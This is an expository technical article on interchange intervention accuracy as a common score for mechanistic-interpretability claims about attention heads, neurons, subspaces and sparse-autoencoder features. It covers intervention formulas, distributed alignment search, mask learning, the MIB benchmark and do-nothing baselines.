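# Interchange Intervention Accuracy as a Common Measure for Circuit Claims About Heads, Neurons, Subspaces and Dictionary Features

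## What interchange intervention accuracy measures and why units make claims hard to compare

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score for explanations of how a neural network carries out a task. Each explanation pairs a short algorithm with the internal parts of the network that supposedly perform its steps. To test the explanation, a researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites those parts with the values they take on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. IIA is the share of trials in which it does. The score comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, and researchers can in principle apply it to any part of a network.

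That generality matters because researchers have not agreed on what the parts are. Suppose one group explains a behaviour by four attention heads, another by a subspace of the network's internal vectors, and a third by a few features from a learned dictionary. The groups may have found the same mechanism and described it in three ways, or some of them may be wrong. We can't tell from the claims alone whether they agree or which has better evidence.

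Sometimes the link between two descriptions is known. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. It first locates the behaviour in subspaces, then uses those subspaces to find the individual neurons that write to them. The final explanation consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. More often the link is disputed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features of transcoders (networks trained to imitate one layer using sparsely active features) are "neurons in disguise". It adds that if features do correspond to combinations of neurons, explanations built from features may be more compact simply because each feature merges several neurons into one item.

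*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), which surveys the field by type of unit, observed that researchers often leave their basic causal units undefined. It called for standardized evaluations that would allow principled comparison between units, and IIA is a candidate for such an evaluation.

### The units

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called a hidden vector. A transformer, the design behind current language models, receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which the layers read from and add to in turn. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weighted sum of vectors from the positions up to and including the current one, then adding the result to the residual stream. The other main component, the MLP block, works on one position at a time. It expands the vector,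 applies a non-linear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back to the original length.

A circuit claim can be about four kinds of unit: attention heads, neurons, subspaces and dictionary features. A neuron, in the broad sense that benchmark builders use, is one coordinate of any hidden vector in its standard basis, whether or not a non-linearity precedes it. A subspace is a set of directions, each of which may combine many neurons. A dictionary feature usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without task labels to rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A unit's site is its layer, token position and component.

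None of these units is an obviously natural way to divide a model. In the small model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes, the head that attends most strongly to the previous token gives it only about 60% of its attention, so "the previous-token head" may well do other things too. Even "neuron" has more than one meaning. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the MLP block's coordinates after the down-projection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the coordinates before it, and with this and one other change finds neuron explanations as sparse and as faithful as those built from SAE features. A reader who saw only the word "neurons" in both places would miss why the results differ.

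### Swapping and scoring

The score is based on an operation called the interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. A high-level causal model expresses this hypothesis as variables and the rules linking them. An alignment is the proposal that a particular site in the network holds the variable x + y.

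Suppose the network is run on the base input (1, 2, 3), and the source input (4, 5, 6) supplies the new value. In the algorithm, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and leaves z at 3, so the prediction is 12. In the network, the researcher records the vector at the chosen site while the network processes (4, 5, 6), then runs (1, 2, 3) with the recorded vector in place of the original. An output of 12 supports the alignment. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect on the answer, and 15 would suggest that the site also carries z.

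Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a percentage. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

$$
\mathrm{IIA}(V,\Pi)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|^{2}}\sum_{b\in\mathcal X}\;\sum_{s\in\mathcal X}\mathbf 1\Big[\,\mathcal H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\kappa\big(\mathcal N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)\Big].
$$

Here $\mathcal X$ is the set of inputs, which gives $|\mathcal X|^2$ ordered pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $\mathcal H$ is the high-level causal model, $V$ is the variable under test, and $\mathcal H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the model's output on $b$ when $V$ is set to the value it would take on $s$. The alignment $\Pi$ matches $V$ with a set of units $\Pi(V)$ in the network $\mathcal N$. The function $\kappa$ translates the network's raw output into the high-level model's terms, for instance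 by picking the most probable answer. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Running every pair is infeasible for a language model, so researchers estimate the score from a sample.

When the score is 1, every swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for that variable. Geiger and colleagues treat a score below 1 as a measure of how far a person can justifiably reason about the algorithm in place of the network.

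### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

The same 2022 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. The task is Boolean conjunction, which returns True only if two truth values, p and q, are both True. The algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, then computes their conjunction. The network codes True as 1 and False as 0 and has two neurons, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q. Its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1, and a value above zero counts as True. The alignment matches V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

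| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network answers all four inputs correctly. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and testing two variables on each pair gives 32 swaps. One swap that fails replaces V₁ in the base (False, True) with its value from the source (True, False). The algorithm has p = True from the source and q = True from the base, so it predicts True. The network has 0.45 from the source and 0.50 from the base, which gives −0.05, or False. Six of the 32 swaps fail, so interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

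This happens because each neuron responds mainly to its own input but also slightly to the other. These two small leaks of 0.05 lift the sum over the threshold when both inputs are True. A swap that combines values from two different inputs loses one or both leaks.

An accuracy of 81.25% is worse than it looks in one respect, because a network that always output False would score 75%. The algorithm predicts False for 24 of the 32 swaps and True for the other eight. Of those eight, the network passes only the two in which base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. But the score is harsh in another respect, because four of the six failures land exactly on zero, and a rule that read zero as True would raise the score to 93.75%.

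Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a failed swap. The new network gives the same four answers as before, so its ordinary accuracy is unchanged, but its IIA is 100%.

The choice of unit can also change the score. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another two-neuron network for conjunction, whose weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees. When single neurons are swapped, two of the 32 swaps fail. If the researcher first rotates the hidden vector back and swaps the new coordinates, every swap succeeds. The network, algorithm and inputs are the same in both tests, but the claim about neurons scores 93.75% and the claim about directions scores 100%.

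### Two variables in a multiple-choice question

A richer example is a language model answering multiple-choice questions with four options. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, hypothesize that the model first works out the position of the right option, a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter printed at that position. Their high-level causal model therefore has two variables to test, the position and the answer letter.

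In one of their pairs, both questions state that salmon meat is pink and ask what colour it is. The options differ:

| Position | Base input | Source input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. gray | E. gray |
| 2 | B. black | Z. black |
| 3 | C. white | F. pink |
| 4 | D. pink | L. white |

Without an intervention, the model should answer D to the base input and F to the source input. Replacing the base input's position value with the source input's, which is 3, makes the algorithm predict C, the letter at position 3 in the base input's list, although C stands for white. Replacing the answer letter instead makes it predict F, which appears nowhere in the base input.

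The pair is useful because swapping the position should produce a different answer from swapping the letter. If both questions used the letters A to D, the source's right answer would be C, and swapping either variable should produce C. One group could then claim that some head carries the position, another that it carries the letter, and both could report success. With new letters in the source, at most one of them can be right about any given swap. If the model still answers D, the swap supports neither claim.

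### The benchmark

The example comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the main attempt so far to compare claims about different units on a common basis. Its two tracks share four tasks: indirect object identification (completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"), two-digit arithmetic, the multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, plus a fifth that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known mechanism for indirect object identification. The circuit localization track asks which components and connections matter for a task, and scores the answer by how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything else is replaced. The causal variable localization track asks which units hold a given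 variable, and adds a fifth task, RAVEL, about the country, continent and language of cities. The score in this track is IIA, except on indirect object identification, where it is the squared error in the model's numerical preference between the two names. Entrants submit a site and a featurizer, a function that re-expresses the hidden vector in new coordinates, so the track can compare a neuron with an SAE feature.

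A circuit claim in the usual sense, a list of heads and the connections between them, thus belongs by default to the track that does not use IIA. Computing an IIA for it requires first specifying which variable each head is supposed to hold. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this for indirect object identification in GPT-2. In the published account of that task, "name mover" heads write the answer and "subject-inhibition" heads feed into them. The study aligns the output variable with the name movers and an intermediate variable with the subject-inhibition heads, and runs 200 prompt pairs on each of three random seeds. In the unmodified model, the IIA is 0.995 for the name movers and 0.645 for the subject-inhibition heads. Both scores are for the same algorithm and model, so it would be misleading to speak of "the IIA of the circuit".

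### How the score took its present form

Researchers used interchange interventions before they scored them with IIA. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied them to a BERT language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They sampled 1,000 examples, ran all million ordered pairs for each candidate site, and measured partial success by the largest group of examples within which every swap worked in both directions. This group measure is stricter than an average because it identifies a set of inputs on which the algorithm always holds, whereas an IIA of 80% doesn't show which inputs the failures involve. The group measure also quickly becomes unwieldy, since the number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples.

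The same study gave a reason for preferring swaps to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a hidden vector. A probe shows that information is present, but a claim about mechanism also requires evidence that the network uses it. Probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every site examined, but swaps showed that only a few of those sites affected the answer in the right way.

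The 2022 paper replaced the largest group with the share of successful swaps and named this measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The 2023 paper extended the swap to rotated coordinates and introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn the rotation. The journal version of the theory, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), defines IIA as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions. The 2022 formula gives every pair of inputs equal weight, while the 2025 definition lets whoever computes the score choose the weights. For example, if all the weight goes to pairs in which base and source are the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

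### The case for neutrality

The argument for using IIA as a common measure is that units enter the formula only through $\Pi(V)$, which specifies what to overwrite. The rest of the formula compares outputs, and an output is the letter C or the letter F whether the researcher swapped a head or a direction. To compare results, two groups therefore need the same model, the same high-level causal model and the same pairs of inputs, but they don't have to describe the model's parts in the same terms.

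Geiger and colleagues count heads, single activations and orthogonal directions as separable components with distinct mechanisms. They want to "remain agnostic to the exact units of analysis that will prove essential", and they treat the usefulness of any way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. On this view, a graded measure of faithfulness allows "apples-to-apples comparisons" between methods.

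The position describes the formula correctly, but it depends on choices that the formula leaves open. The 2025 paper lists three things that users of its framework must choose: how to judge the similarity of two outcomes, which interventions to run and how often, and how to summarize the results. IIA uses exact agreement of outputs for the first and an average for the third. It doesn't specify which interventions to run, how often to run them, or how the units are chosen. The same formula applies to a subspace tuned on thousands of swaps and a head picked by inspection.

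IIA also leaves out the inner workings of the high-level causal model, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The score depends on the algorithm only through its output after the swap, so the variables, the rules and the order of the steps have no further effect. For the multiple-choice task, they replace the whole algorithm with two lines, a list of the four labels and a rule for which of them an interchange should produce, and still have enough to train and test a subspace. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit in their own benchmark, where the score reflects how well one variable matches the chosen units and does not cover the high-level causal model as a whole. Their model of the multiple-choice task gets the position from a lookup table and does not specify how it is found. Two language models could therefore get the same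 IIA for the position variable even if one matched the colour word in the question against each option in turn and the other compared all four at once.

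## Writing claims about heads, neurons, subspaces and dictionary features in one form

To compute an interchange intervention accuracy, we turn $\Pi(V)$, the units that a claim assigns to the variable $V$, into an operation. This operation takes the hidden vectors from the base and source runs and returns the vector with which the network continues. The operations for heads, neurons, subspaces and dictionary features are all special cases of one general operation.

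A claim in the common form names a variable of the high-level causal model, a site, a featurizer $F$ and a set of selected coordinates. The researcher passes the base vector $h_b$ and the source vector $h_s$ through the featurizer, copies the selected coordinates from the source's list into the base's list, and converts the result back:

$$
h' = F^{-1}\big(m\odot F(h_s)+(1-m)\odot F(h_b)\big).
$$

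Here $m$ is a list of ones (for selected coordinates) and zeros (for the rest), and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network then continues its computation from $h'$. Geiger and colleagues defined this operation in 2023 and used it with rotations. The 2025 theory by Geiger and colleagues allows any invertible change of variables, including non-linear ones, that leaves the network's inputs unchanged. Both definitions also allow several sources at once, where each source supplies a separate group of coordinates and the remaining coordinates keep their base values.

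### The edit for each unit

The units differ in the featurizer and in what the swap selects.

| Unit | Featurizer | Selected coordinates | Edited vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | None (the head's output as it is) | All | $h_s$ |
| Neuron | None | The chosen neurons | $h_b$, with the chosen entries taken from $h_s$ |
| Subspace | A rotation | The rotated coordinates that span the subspace | $h_b+UU^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$ |
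| SAE feature | The encoder, plus an error term | The chosen features | $h_b+\sum_{i\in S}\big(f_i(h_s)-f_i(h_b)\big)v_i$ |

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so $UU^{\top}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. For an SAE, $S$ is the set of chosen features, $f_i(h)$ is the encoder's activation for feature $i$, and $v_i$ is that feature's decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds for each unit of activation.

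Suppose the site holds only two numbers, with the base vector (1, 0) and the source vector (0, 2). If the claim is about a whole head and the site is that head's output, the network continues with (0, 2). If the claim is about the first neuron, only the first number changes, so the network continues with (0, 0).

For the subspace along (1, 1), the source minus the base is (−1, 2). The part of this difference along (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and adding it to the base gives (1.5, 0.5). Both original coordinates change, and the second moves only a quarter of the way to its source value.

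Suppose an SAE feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder measures how far a vector extends in that direction. The activation is 0.6 on the base and 1.6 on the source, so the swap adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (1.6, 0.8). Without a threshold, this is a subspace swap along (0.6, 0.8). Real SAEs have thresholds, which keep most features off on most inputs. If the encoder subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, the activations become 0 and 0.6, and the edited vector is (1.36, 0.48). Another common design leaves the activation unchanged once it passes the threshold, so the activations are 0 and 1.6, and the edited vector is (1.96, 1.28).

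A claim about "the direction (0.6, 0.8)" is therefore incomplete if the direction came from an SAE, because the size of the edit depends on the encoder. A trained encoder may also read along a different direction from the one the decoder writes along, and then even an SAE without a threshold doesn't perform the projection in the table.

An MLP neuron taken before the down-projection adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Swapping the neuron therefore changes the block's output by the change in activation times that vector. This edit has the same form as the SAE edit, except that there is no reconstruction error to keep. "Neuron" can also mean one coordinate of the block's output, after the down-projection, and swapping that coordinate is a different edit.

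Other translations change the claim, such as restating a claim about a head as one about the subspace of the residual stream it writes to. Each head in GPT-2 Small produces 64 numbers, which the model writes into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional residual stream. Other heads and MLP blocks can also write to that subspace, so swapping it also swaps their contributions. Claims about different sites can all use the common form, and moving a claim to another site produces a new claim that needs its own test.

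### Why an SAE needs an error term

An SAE only approximates the vector it receives. The exact equation is

$$
h=\sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i+c+\varepsilon(h),
$$

where $c$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $h$ that the SAE misses. The theory of causal abstraction requires an invertible featurizer. An SAE's encoder and decoder satisfy this only if the error is zero for every input, and Geiger and colleagues note that in practice it never is. They therefore describe SAEs as approximate transformations of the network.

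The usual fix is to treat the reconstruction error as an extra block of coordinates that is never swapped. In MIB's code, the SAE featurizer returns the error along with the feature activations, and the inverse step adds the base input's error back after decoding. The constant and the unselected features then cancel, leaving the formula in the table.

The example with a subtracted threshold shows why the swap should keep the SAE's error. Suppose the SAE has only that one feature and no constant. The feature is off on the base, so the SAE reconstructs (1, 0) as (0, 0) and the whole base vector is error. If the researcher dropped the error, the swap would give (0.36, 0.48) instead of (1.36, 0.48). Even swapping the base with itself would turn (1, 0) into (0, 0). A failure after such an edit would be evidence about the quality of the reconstruction but little evidence about the feature.

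But keeping the base's error limits what swapping SAE features can change. Selecting every neuron, or every coordinate of a rotation, swaps the full vector and gives (0, 2) here. Selecting every SAE feature gives the source's reconstruction plus the base's error, which in the example is still (1.36, 0.48). Anything the dictionary misses stays at its base value. If the network stores part of the variable in the error, no choice of features will move all of it. A low score may then reflect a poor dictionary, even if a better one has a feature for the variable.

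The error term also doesn't give the SAE every property of a rotation. The activations and error together recover the original vector, so the map is invertible in that sense. But the swap combines activations from the source with an error from the base, and the encoder may never produce that combination. In the example, the swap is meant to set the feature to 0.6. Encoding the edited vector (1.36, 0.48) gives 0.2 instead, because the base was below the threshold and part of the added amount went into reaching it. The encoder returns 0.6 only after the same swap is repeated on this vector, which moves it to (1.6, 0.8).

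This violates a condition in Geiger and colleagues' definition of a modular feature. Interventions on different features must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a feature must override an earlier one on the same feature. Heads, neurons and orthogonal directions satisfy this condition. An SAE feature satisfies it only if the researcher keeps the activations and the error separate and decodes once at the end. Interchange intervention accuracy is still well defined, since it requires only an edited vector, but it is less justified to interpret the edit as "this feature now has its source value".

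### How DAS and mask learning find the coordinates

For some claims, a researcher has already chosen the coordinates, for example by picking out a head after studying its attention pattern. Most other claims require a search to find the coordinates, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace.

1. The researcher fixes the site and the number of dimensions, $k$. The network and the high-level causal model stay frozen throughout.
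2. For each sampled pair of base and source inputs, the high-level causal model computes the output that should follow from swapping the variable. This output becomes the training label.
3. The network processes both inputs up to the site. An orthogonal matrix, at first arbitrary, rotates the two hidden vectors. The first $k$ coordinates of the source replace those of the base, the inverse matrix rotates the result back, and the network finishes the base run.
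4. A cross-entropy loss compares the network's output with the label. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to reduce the loss, and keeps it orthogonal.
5. After many pairs, the first $k$ rotated coordinates are the proposed subspace, and the researcher computes its interchange intervention accuracy.

DAS trains only the rotation, so it can't make the network learn a new computation as retraining could. It can only search for a direction in which the existing network already responds as the label requires. Researchers still set the number of dimensions by hand, and this choice affects the score.

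Geiger and colleagues tested several intervention sizes on a small network with 16 neurons per layer. The network receives four objects and outputs whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The high-level causal model has one variable for each pair's equality. In the first layer, interchange intervention accuracy was 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00 at intervention sizes of 1, 2 and 8. A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 0.60 in that layer. These scores come from the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they show what the search can find but not how well the result generalizes to new pairs.

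The same paper gives a reason to include the variable in the claim, since naming only the subspace would not show whether a network stores a relation or the items it relates. Its second task uses a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word. DAS found subspaces at layer 9 that scored 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". A further rotation inside those subspaces found smaller parts that behaved like the identity of a single word, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspaces were therefore described nearly as well as two stored words, from which later layers could work out the relation. On the equality task, the same test scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. This supports the view that the network in that task stores equality itself.

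Mask learning selects which existing coordinates to swap. Geiger and colleagues call it differential binary masking, and MIB calls it desiderata-based masking. Each coordinate gets one trainable number, which a smooth function turns into a weight between 0 and 1. During training, the weight sets the proportion in which the coordinate's source and base values are mixed. With a weight of 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, the example vectors would give (0.5, 0). The labels and loss can be the same as in DAS, but the gradient changes the weights rather than the coordinates. Training usually pushes the weights toward 0 or 1, and the researcher rounds them at the end. Rounding can lower the score if the mask relied on partial swaps during training.

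A mask works on any list of coordinates, so the same procedure can select neurons, SAE features or the principal components of the hidden vectors (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them). Before MIB, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, trained masks over the features of four public SAEs to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. They used masks over plain neurons as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference, and the SAEs struggled to match even the neurons.

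Their design selects neurons and features by the same method, which removes one difference between them. DAS still differs from both because it learns its coordinates from the swap results, while a mask can only select from existing coordinates. The SAE learned its dictionary without task labels, but its features were selected using those labels, and the claim under test includes that selection. The common description of SAEs as unsupervised is therefore only partly true here.

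Other methods select coordinates without running any swaps. The weights of a linear probe trained to predict a variable span a subspace that can be used directly. A probe with a penalty on the number of inputs it uses can select SAE features or neurons that correlate with the variable. Claims about these coordinates fit the common form equally well. However, swaps are a more independent test of them than of coordinates chosen by DAS or mask learning, which optimize for success on swaps.

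### The subject-inhibition heads as a translated claim

Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small is a real example of this translation. The published circuit contains four subject-inhibition heads (heads 3 and 9 in layer 7 and heads 6 and 10 in layer 8, counting from zero). In the sentence about Mary and John, they make later heads attend less to John. They could do this by passing on the position where the repeated name first appeared (second of the two names), the name itself (John), or both.

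To test this role with swaps, Mueller and colleagues provide two variables in MIB, one for the position and one for the token. The site is the output of the four heads. The claim about whole heads selects everything at that site for either variable, so testing either one makes the same edit to the network. If Tom is the repeated name in the source sentence and stands first, replacing the heads' output brings over both "first" and "Tom". But the high-level causal model makes separate predictions for changing the position while John remains the name to avoid, and for changing the name while the position stays the same. One edit can't match both predictions when they differ.

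A claim about neurons or subspaces inside the same heads is more flexible than one about whole heads, because it can select different coordinates for each variable, and its errors in the benchmark are lower. Using each head's whole output gives errors of 2.45 and 2.82 on the two variables. Masked neurons reduce these to 2.22 and 2.35, and DAS reduces them to 2.20 and 2.08. Ordinary neurons therefore do almost as well as a learned subspace on the first variable, but clearly worse on the second.

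MIB scores this task by squared error, so lower is better. The high-level causal model predicts a difference in logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. It predicts a number because, if a swap changes the position but not the name, the two signals can favour different answers, and a number can show how far the preference shifts.

The drawback is that MIB doesn't use one measure throughout. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, whereas squared error depends on the scale of the logits. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 1.6 to 1.7 logits for whole heads and 1.4 to 1.5 for DAS, which makes the gap look smaller than the raw figures do. Neither the squared errors nor their square roots can be averaged with the accuracies from the other tasks. They also can't be compared with the accuracy of 0.645 that *Circuit Condensation*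 reported for GPT-2's subject-inhibition heads, although the claims are closely related.

### Circuits given as edges

A circuit given as a list of connections has sites in abundance, but no variable for the high-level causal model to swap.

Geiger and colleagues express this kind of claim in their theory as a high-level causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit. The output is whatever the full network produces when the switch is off, and it should still show the behaviour that the circuit supposedly explains when the switch is on. The claim can therefore be true or false, but the model has no variable for a position, a name or any other intermediate result, so two groups could agree on every edge and still disagree about what the edges carry.

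Causal scrubbing tests a circuit by replacing activations with ones from other inputs. It comes closer to the common form because it uses a hypothesized algorithm, but only to choose those inputs. For a connection inside the circuit, the replacement must come from an input on which the relevant variable has the same value, so if the hypothesis is correct, the behaviour should persist. Causal scrubbing does not change a variable in the algorithm and check whether the network changes to match, so in this theory it also reduces to the model with a switch.

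To obtain an accuracy for an edge, a researcher has to add a variable and then intervene on the connection alone, which path patching does. For example, a network might have a component $r$ that computes $a + c$ and an output of $a + r$. On the base input, $a$ is 1 and $c$ is 2, so $r$ is 3 and the output is 4. On the source input, $a$ is 5. Swapping $a$ itself changes both of its uses, so $r$ becomes 7 and the output becomes 12. Path patching from $a$ to $r$ first computes what $r$ would be with the source's $a$, which is 7. It then runs the base input with $r$ fixed at 7 and $a$ left at 1 everywhere else, so the output is 8. In the formal theory, this is an interchange intervention whose swapped-in value comes from another interchange intervention. It can test what an edge carries if the claim specifies what that is.

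Even this wouldn't capture everything in a wiring diagram, which also describes what each component computes and from which inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation that comes closer. The relation requires the high-level and low-level models to agree on the effects of interventions, and also requires each high-level mechanism to correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. The paper leaves open how often real examples meet this stricter condition, and the relation has no graded score like accuracy.

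Adding a steering vector to the residual stream may reliably change a network's behaviour even if the network's own activations have the same value along that direction for every input. Swapping that value between inputs then changes nothing. The steering result is still evidence about how to control the network, but the direction doesn't correspond to any variable in the network's normal computation.

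For circuits given as edges, MIB uses a separate score called faithfulness. Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$
f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)},
$$

where $m(\mathcal N)$ is the value for the full network, $m(C)$ is the value when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a counterfactual input, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when everything does. If the full network scores 3, the empty circuit −1 and the proposed circuit 2, the faithfulness is 3/4. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can score above 1.

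Measuring faithfulness at only one size would reward whoever submitted the largest circuit, so the benchmark measures it at a range of sizes and plots a curve. It summarizes the curve with two areas. The area under the curve is large for methods that find strongly performing circuits with few connections. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is small for methods whose circuits behave like the full network, and it increases when faithfulness exceeds 1 as well as when it falls short.

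The horizontal axis raises the problem of units again, because some methods select edges, some select whole components and some select neurons. MIB puts them on one scale with a weighted edge count:

$$
|C|=\sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u^{C}|}{|N_u|}.
$$

The sum runs over the connections from a component $u$ to a component $v$ in the circuit. $N_u$ is the set of neurons in $u$'s output, and $N_u^{C}$ is the subset that the circuit includes. Suppose a component has 768 output neurons and 100 outgoing connections. Including the whole component adds 100 to the count, including half of its neurons adds 50, and including a single neuron adds about 0.13.

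This makes the size of a circuit of neurons comparable with that of a circuit of heads, assuming that each neuron in a component counts for an equal share of the component's connections. The assumption is harder to extend to dictionary features. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features for a vector of 768 numbers, with only a few dozen active on any input, so the connections could be divided equally among all the features or only among the active ones.

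## Choosing the counterfactual inputs

To score a claim in the common form, a researcher must first choose pairs of base and source inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over those pairs, so a comparison between a head and a subspace holds only for the pairs used to test both. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes each score of this kind as an expected value over declared distributions of inputs and of interventions. Changing either distribution changes what the score measures, even if the network, algorithm and units stay the same.

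The source inputs also help define the task. For indirect object identification, MIB's circuit track uses sources in which a third person, Bob, gives the apple and there is no right answer. Its variable track keeps Mary and John but changes who comes first, who gives the apple, or both. Mueller and colleagues point out that using a randomly chosen replacement name changes the task from producing the right name to preferring the indirect object over a random name. A head may matter for only one of these tasks.

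The choice of input pairs can affect a circuit claim before anyone scores it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's measured importance as a random variable that depends on how researchers sample the inputs and their counterfactual sources. They resampled their datasets 100 times, reran the search for circuits, and found that small changes in the data could produce very different circuits. The choice of pairs also matters for a list of heads taken from a published circuit, because researchers used pairs to select those heads.

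### The do-nothing score

Suppose an alignment is inert, meaning that swapping its units never changes the network's output. It still passes every trial in which the algorithm predicts no change. Let $q$ be the share of pairs for which the algorithm makes that prediction, and suppose that the network answers every base input correctly. Then

$$
\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{inert}}=\Pr\big[\mathcal H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\kappa(\mathcal N(b))\big]=\Pr\big[\mathcal H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathcal H(b)\big]=q.
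$$

The first step holds because the swap has no effect, and the second holds because the network and the algorithm agree on the base input. So the do-nothing score is $q$, which depends on the algorithm and the pairs and is the same for a head, a neuron or a dictionary feature. If the network gets some base inputs wrong, an inert alignment usually scores a little below $q$.

The do-nothing score can be high. In the two-neuron network for conjunction, swapping a variable leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged in 24 of the 32 trials, so an inert alignment would score 75%. The real alignment scored 81.25%, only 6.25 points higher.

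For an alignment that does have an effect, the score splits into two rates:

$$
\mathrm{IIA}=q\,k+(1-q)\,c.
$$

Here $k$ is the share of no-change pairs on which the network keeps its answer, and $c$ is the share of change pairs on which it switches to the predicted new answer. An inert alignment has $k=1$ and $c=0$. An alignment scores below $q$ if it disturbs more answers that should stay the same than it correctly changes.

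### The do-nothing score in MIB

For the answer position in multiple-choice questions, MIB uses three kinds of source input. The first moves the right answer to another position, the second replaces the option letters, and the third does both. When only the letters change, the right answer is at the same position in base and source, so swapping the position should not change the output. MIB weights the three kinds equally, so an intervention that does nothing scores 1/3.

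For the carry variable in two-digit addition, half of the sources are random sums. According to the appendix of Mueller and colleagues' paper, the other half introduce a carry where the base has none and remove it where the base has one. The appendix gives the example of replacing 27 + 64 with 21 + 60, which removes a carry. In the main text, Mueller and colleagues instead describe these sources as ones that do not change the carry. But their example there, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, also removes a carry, because 7 + 5 produces one and 1 + 1 does not. They also write in the same paragraph that these pairs always require a change in the output.

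An inert alignment thus fails on all of the carry-flipping pairs and passes on about half of the random ones. Of the 100 possible combinations of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so if every digit is equally likely, two random sums agree on the carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. The inert alignment's overall score is half of that, or about 25%. If the description in the main text were right, the score would be about 75%.

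Muratore and Mathis provide a check on both derivations. They swapped random subspaces at the benchmark's sites, using 16 dimensions for each variable, as DAS does. These swaps scored 33% on the answer position and 26% on the carry, almost exactly what making no swap would score. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so swapping a random 16-dimensional subspace rarely changes the answer.

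The two controls come apart when the subspace is larger. The table gives results for Gemma-2, as percentages averaged over layers.

| Variable | Do-nothing score | Random subspace | Full-vector swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 33 | 33 | 44 |
| Answer letter | Near 0 | 19 | 61 |
| Carry | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| City's continent | At least 50 | 61 | 48 |
| City's country | At least 50 | 50 | 49 |
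| City's language | At least 50 | 55 | 45 |

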